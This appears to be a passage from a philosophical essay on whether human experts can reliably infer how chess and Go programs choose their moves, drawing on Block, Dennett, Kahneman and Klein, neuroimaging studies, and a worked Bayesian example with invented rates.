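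Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He added that Dennett concedes the argument by adopting a new definition that sets a condition on the process inside the system. The condition is also unclear. If a system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion, a cleverly compressed table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also work only on problems of limited size.

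Block seems right about the definition, but Dennett's reply is more useful for a player facing a real program. No table could cover the middle game, so a program that consistently plays it well must be working something out. Players who sensed this in Deep Blue or AlphaGo were correct. Dennett's reply doesn't settle what the program was working out or how, and most of the disputed remarks were about that.

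In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre (2019) applies Block's objection to actual game programs. He thinks the objection shows that Deep Blue did not really play chess, because the program used a "look-up tree" and knowledge supplied by experts. He finds the objection much less plausible for AlphaGo, which learned for itself.

This is unfair to Deep Blue. It did use stored games, but its search also generated and scored new positions, and nobody had written down the pawn sacrifice of 1996 in advance. Learning is not a clear dividing line either, since researchers could train a network to reproduce a tablebase. Lyre is more convincing when he says that good performance does not justify attributing intelligence unless researchers also understand at least part of the system's internal structure. He also usefully points out, in favour of the programs, that a word like "tree" refers to something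 outside language, while a Go stone has no meaning beyond its role in the game, so a program that has mastered that role may not be missing anything.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. Behaviour can be similarly revealing in chess if the test goes beyond ordinary games. Suppose the organisers announce that rooks may move at most four squares. A person can adjust immediately, but a tablebase will give wrong answers until somebody rebuilds it. A classical program's search will work once its list of legal moves is changed, though its evaluation formula may overvalue rooks. An opponent could learn a good deal about the process from these failures, but they don't occur in tournament games because the rules stay the same.

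Dennett returned to the subject in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), where he was impatient with the objection that machines don't play chess the way people do. In a passage reposted by Bioethics Today, he wrote that the best computer chess was almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers did not know when to accept a draw. This similarity is good evidence that a machine can play chess, but it doesn't support a claim about the process behind the moves, because Jones's chess was also indistinguishable from a grandmaster's.

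### When to trust an expert's intuition

An expert's feeling about a process could be reliable even if the expert cannot justify it. Chess masters often judge a position correctly before they can say why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such feelings deserve trust. They came from opposing camps. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure.

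Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that are regularly associated with the outcome, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, while long-term political forecasting meets neither. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, since people can feel equally sure in both kinds of environment. They also observed that professionals may be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, without noticing the difference.

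Judging moves and judging the process behind them could be two such tasks. A player who misjudges a move usually finds out within minutes, when the opponent replies, or that evening, when a program analyses the game. A professional is corrected in this way many thousands of times. For most of the period covered here, players were almost never corrected about how a program had chosen its move. What Kasparov learned about the pawn sacrifice of 1996 was a rare exception.

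Chess and Go players often go over a game with their human opponent afterwards, and each can ask what the other was thinking. The answers are not always accurate, since people have limited access to their own pattern recognition. Still, a player who hears hundreds of them can learn which moves tend to come from which plans. A player who then interprets a program's moves in the same way is relying on cues learned from people.

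The cues may also be less regular for programs. Very different methods can produce the same move, and programs change quickly. By 1997 Kasparov's rule that computers always prefer material was already unreliable. A player who had learned perfectly how the programs of 2005 played could still have been wrong about those of 2017.

### Do open programs provide the missing feedback?

The situation has improved since programs such as KataGo became available to everyone. Anyone can now see which moves the program examined, how many visits each received, what it expected to follow and how its estimate changed. This allows a player to check some process claims within seconds:

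| Claim about a move | What could test it |
|---|---|
| "It saw my reply coming" | The line of play it expected when it chose the move |
| "It played that by instinct" | Whether its network ranked the move first before the search |
| "It thought it was winning" | Its estimate at the time |
| "It was preparing an attack" | Experiments on the network, and then only in part |

Such a record would have kept Morse from misjudging what KataGo had foreseen in its game against itself.

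This is a good reply to the argument that players never get feedback, but its force depends on how they use the programs. To learn from a mistake, a player has to make a definite guess before looking at the answer. Players normally use a program to find better moves, so they see its recommendation first and then think of a reason for it. Any reason that fits the move will seem correct. They might become very good at predicting KataGo's moves without getting any better at explaining them.

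A list of candidate moves and visits would also not show what happens inside Leela's network, which looks ahead in some puzzles before any search begins. A player who guessed that Leela had chosen a move by pattern recognition, and then saw that it had used no search, would wrongly take the guess as confirmed.

If players practise in the right way, open programs can therefore help them form reliable impressions of a program's search. We have much less reason to trust their impressions of what happens inside a network, including the common impression that a program has a plan.

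### When only the label changes

Several experiments have tested how people respond to an opponent that plays the same way whether they believe it is human or a machine. *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game* (Gallagher, Jack and colleagues, 2002), named after Dennett's idea, describes one in which volunteers played rock, paper, scissors in a brain scanner. They believed they were playing against the experimenter in some rounds and a computer in others, but the opponent's choices during the scans followed a random sequence in both cases. When they thought they faced a person, they showed more activity in the anterior paracingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is often active when people think about what others have in mind.

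In *Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008), participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They thought they were playing against a computer, a simple robot, a humanlike robot or a person, but all four opponents chose at random. Activity in two brain regions associated with thinking about other minds increased in that order, and participants enjoyed the games more when the opponent was more humanlike. They had seen the opponents beforehand, so appearance as well as the label could have influenced them.

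*How do we think machines think?* (Chaminade et al., 2012) also used rock, paper, scissors, but its results only partly matched the earlier ones. Brain regions associated with thinking about other minds responded when people believed they were playing a human, but not when they believed they were playing a humanoid robot with artificial intelligence. Some other regions, connected with attention and movement, responded most to the human, less to the robot and least to a computer that played at random. The effect of labelling an opponent human looks fairly robust, but it is unclear whether labelling it an intelligent machine has part of the same effect.

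There was no strategy to detect in any of the three studies, so the opponent's reasoning cannot explain the difference. The studies are clearer evidence for the effect of expectations than the famous matches are, because Kasparov's and Lee's opponents did play unusual moves.

The results do not transfer directly to grandmasters. The games were very simple, the players were not experts, and activity in a brain region is only indirect evidence of what someone believes. The opponent also played at random, so the label was the only information players had about it. The label may have less influence when the moves contain strong clues. The judges in Nakamichi's blind test used such clues, and a blind test is the best way to separate their effect from that of the label.

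### How far an impression should change a belief

Suppose a grandmaster says of a program's move, "It planned that." We can test the claim by counting a move as planned if the program's search had already found the main follow-up when it chose the move. Suppose also that half of the program's striking moves are planned, and that grandmasters say this after 90 per cent of the planned moves and 70 per cent of the unplanned ones.

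Out of 200 striking moves, 100 are planned and 100 are not. The grandmasters make the remark for 90 of the planned moves and 70 of the others, so they are right in 90 cases out of 160, or 56 per cent. Before the remark, a listener should have thought it 50 per cent likely that the move was planned, so the remark adds very little, even though grandmasters recognise nine planned moves out of ten.

Their silence is more informative. They make no such remark after 40 of the moves, and only 10 of these are planned. The listener's belief should then drop from 50 to 25 per cent. With other invented rates, the results look like this:

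| Remark after planned moves | Remark after unplanned moves | Chance of a plan after the remark | Chance of a plan without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The expert in the third row misses more than half of the planned moves, but this expert's remark is much stronger evidence of a plan because it is rare when there is none. How often experts see a plan where there is none matters more here than how often they recognise a real one. There is reason to expect this error to be common, because players usually comment on a move after they have seen it succeed, when almost any strong move looks prepared. They also comment on moves that surprised them, and surprise leads them to look for a purpose.

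Agreement among experts helps only if they reach their opinions separately. With the rates in the first row, nine independent grandmasters would all have to say "It planned that" before the listener could be 90 per cent sure that the machine had planned the move. If the grandmasters all learned from the same books and are reacting to the same feature of the move, their nine opinions may provide little more evidence than one. The listener's starting belief also matters. If only one striking move in ten is planned, one grandmaster's remark raises the chance that this move was planned from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

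Researchers could measure the real rates with an open program. They would record its search during many games and pick out pairs of equally strong moves where the program had already found the follow-up to one but not the other. Grandmasters would see only the position and the move, and say which moves they thought the program had planned. The researchers could tell half of them the answer after each judgement. If that half became more accurate on new positions, the moves would contain cues that players can learn, and a lack of feedback would explain much of their earlier unreliability.
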